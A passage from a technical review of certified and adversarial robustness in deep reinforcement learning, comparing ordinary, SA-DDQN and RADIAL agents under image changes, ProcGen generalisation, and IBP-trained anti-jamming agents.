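The first tests used ordinary double DQN agents on Bank Heist, James Bond, Pong, Riverraid and Time Pilot, with ten runs per result. Rotating the Bank Heist screen by 1.4 degrees reduced the score to 2, and shifting it by one pixel in each direction reduced it to 13. A gradient-based attack designed to find the smallest perturbation that changes the action reduced it to 15. The simple changes did about as much harm as this attack in most games, and more in James Bond.

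Korkmaz then applied the same changes to SA-DDQN, the double DQN version of SA-DQN, and to RADIAL. The table gives their impact in the two games tested.

| Change | Bank Heist: ordinary / SA-DDQN / RADIAL | Pong: ordinary / SA-DDQN / RADIAL |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 / 0.881 / 0.959 | 0.996 / 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Compression | 0.984 / 0.960 / 1.000 | 0.962 / 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Perspective | 1.000 / 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.996 / 0.992 / 1.000 |
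| Blur | 0.983 / 0.003 / 0.985 | 1.000 / 0.805 / 0.901 |
| Rotation | 1.000 / 1.000 / 0.992 | 0.990 / 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Shifting | 0.989 / 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 / 1.000 |

Nearly every agent fails completely, because the changes are strong enough to ruin an ordinary agent. Most of the differences between agents are tiny, so these numbers do not show that ordinary agents are more robust. The one large difference favours SA-DDQN, which lost almost none of its score to blur in Bank Heist. RADIAL, which had the better results under PGD at large budgets, gained no such protection there.

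The evidence favoring ordinary agents comes from a further test that varied the strength of the changes. Across a wide range of strengths, the ordinary agents' scores fell less than those of the robustly trained agents. The clearest example is brightness, where adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel reduced the robustly trained agents' scores almost to the minimum but barely affected the ordinary agent's.

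If those numbers are brightness steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, this result is also surprising given the PGD results. A budget of 3/255 allows adding 3 to every pixel, and both SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN kept almost their whole score in Pong and Bank Heist under ten-step PGD at that budget. Either the agents that Korkmaz trained were weaker than the released ones, or PGD failed to find a very simple attack. The larger shifts far exceed what these methods trained for, but ordinary agents survived them, even though PGD defeats those agents at 1/255.

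### Why robust training might increase sensitivity to brightness

Korkmaz explains the result in terms of spatial frequency. Low frequencies describe gradual variation across an image, such as overall brightness, and high frequencies describe fine detail. Gradient attacks mainly add high-frequency patterns, so an agent trained to resist them may become more vulnerable to low-frequency changes. Consistent with this explanation, *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) had earlier found that the smallest perturbations that changed the actions of adversarially trained Atari agents had more of their energy at low frequencies than the smallest that changed the actions of ordinary agents.

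One possible mechanism follows from how the bounds are calculated. A unit that computes the difference between two pixels, *x*₁ − *x*₂, is unaffected if both become brighter by the same amount. But an attacker who is allowed to change each pixel separately by ε can change the difference by 2ε, whereas a unit that copies *x*₁ can change by only ε. Training on worst-case bounds therefore favours copying over subtraction, even though a copying unit passes on every change in brightness. Nobody has shown that this happens in the trained Atari networks, and it would not explain the results for rotation.

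### Bounds for changes to the whole image

Oikarinen and colleagues claim robustness only to norm-bounded perturbations and name changes in brightness and contrast as future work, so their claim can be true even if the agent fails on a brighter image. This limit does not address the criticism that robust training might make agents worse at handling such changes, which matters to anyone choosing between an ordinary agent and a RADIAL agent.

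They suggest extending RADIAL with existing methods for verifying neural networks under "semantic" changes such as rotation and colour. For brightness and contrast, the idea is simple. Every changed pixel has the form

$$\hat s_i=\alpha s_i+\beta,$$

where α sets the contrast and β the brightness, and both are the same for the whole image. The bounding method can treat α and β as the network's inputs and compute the pixels in an extra first layer. The attacker then controls two numbers instead of thousands of pixels.

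IBP would lose most of this advantage. If β lies between −10 and 10, IBP gives every pixel its own interval and allows the difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ to change by up to 20, although a uniform shift doesn't change it. A linear relaxation such as CROWN keeps β as a shared variable, so the two changes cancel. Rotation is harder to bound because each pixel's value is a complicated function of the angle.

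Published reinforcement-learning agents trained on such bounds are hard to find, though some may exist. Smoothing certificates have moved further beyond the usual box of allowed perturbations. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) certifies returns when the total change to an observation, summed over its coordinates, is limited. An attacker could then change one pixel a lot and leave the others alone. The paper also covers attackers who alter a limited number of action coordinates, but it does not specifically address rotation or brightness.

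### Unseen ProcGen levels

Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether RADIAL-PPO's protection carries over to new game levels. They trained agents for 25 million steps on 200 easy levels of three ProcGen games, then tested them on levels from the full range of difficulty. Each score is an average over 1,000 episodes, and the attack is ten-step PGD.

| Game | Agent | Training levels: no attack / 5/255 | Test levels: no attack / 5/255 |
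|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | PPO | 30.2 / 8.8 | 26.1 / 8.5 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 28.0 / 27.5 | 26.1 / 25.8 |
| CoinRun | PPO | 8.3 / 3.3 | 6.7 / 3.4 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 7.1 / 7.3 | 6.7 / 6.7 |
| Jumper | PPO | 8.7 / 3.4 | 4.2 / 3.2 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 6.6 / 6.8 | 3.9 / 3.6 |

The best evidence for RADIAL comes from FruitBot. On the test levels, RADIAL-PPO matches PPO without an attack and scores three times as high under attack at 5/255. On Jumper, RADIAL-PPO loses about a quarter of PPO's ordinary return on the training levels, and its advantage under attack on the test levels is only 0.4 points. RADIAL-PPO's score drops less than PPO's from training to test levels, but mainly because it is lower on the training levels.

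The CoinRun result may be weak evidence of robust perception. Wu and Vorobeychik left this game out of their tests because they found that repeating a single action earns about as much as RADIAL-PPO at any perturbation budget. RADIAL-PPO's scores are nearly constant, as one would expect if it mostly repeats that action, but they do not prove that it does.

The protection also ends abruptly. Under 30-step PGD at 10/255, Wu and Vorobeychik measured scores of −1.2 for RADIAL-PPO and 1.7 for ordinary PPO on FruitBot's test levels. Some of the fall from 25.8 may come from the stronger attack. On Jumper, RADIAL-PPO still scored slightly higher than PPO at 10/255 but lower at 20/255 (2.0 against 2.6). An agent trained on attacked observations, without guaranteed bounds, scored 20.4 on FruitBot's test levels at 20/255.

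These tests combine new levels with the same kind of pixel perturbation. They do not cover changes in how the environment behaves, and Oikarinen and colleagues state that RADIAL does not address such changes.

### Collision avoidance and radio jamming

All the results described so far for SA-PPO and RADIAL come from simulators or video games. They include no trials on physical robots, vehicles or power systems, though such trials may exist.

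Everett and Lütjens (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied CARRL, a defence that needs no retraining, to pedestrian collision avoidance, a classic control task and Pong. It increased robustness to noise and attacks, but its certificate relies on the network's own Q-values. The abstract does not mention a physical robot. Wu and Vorobeychik consider CARRL's linear bounds suitable only for observations with few coordinates.

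Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) do train on IBP bounds in *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty*, which simulates a radio link under attack from three jammers. Three small Q-networks choose the channel, the transmission power and the way the signal encodes data. The agent's estimate of each jammer's power may be wrong by up to 10 watts, while the jammers transmit at about 32 to 200 watts. As in RADIAL, the training loss penalises overlap between the best action's Q-value interval and those of other actions.

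With accurate readings, the IBP-trained agent achieved 2.4% less throughput than an ordinary one. Zhao and colleagues then added random errors in 200 test runs. Within the 10-watt limit, the IBP-trained agent's decisions stayed the same, and about 83% of them matched those the ordinary agent made with accurate readings. When the errors reached 20 watts, the share of the ordinary agent's decisions that matched those it made with accurate readings fell to 42%.

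These higher simulation scores are not certificates. The errors were random, so they may not have included the most damaging readings, and the paper reports neither an action certification rate nor a certified return. The task is also a weak test of how losses build up over time, because the discount factor is 0.3, so a reward two steps away counts for only 9% of its value.

The bounds may also be wrong. The interval rule printed in the paper multiplies each weight by the input's lower value to get the lower bound and by its upper value to get the upper bound, which is valid only if no weight is negative. For *x*₁ − *x*₂ with both inputs in [0, 1], the printed rule gives [0, 0], while the true range is [−1, 1]. The code may use the correct rule, but the method also shrinks each interval towards its centre before comparing them, and two shrunken intervals can be separate even if the original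 ones overlap. The evidence that the agent's decisions are stable therefore comes from the tests, since the bounds don't prove it.
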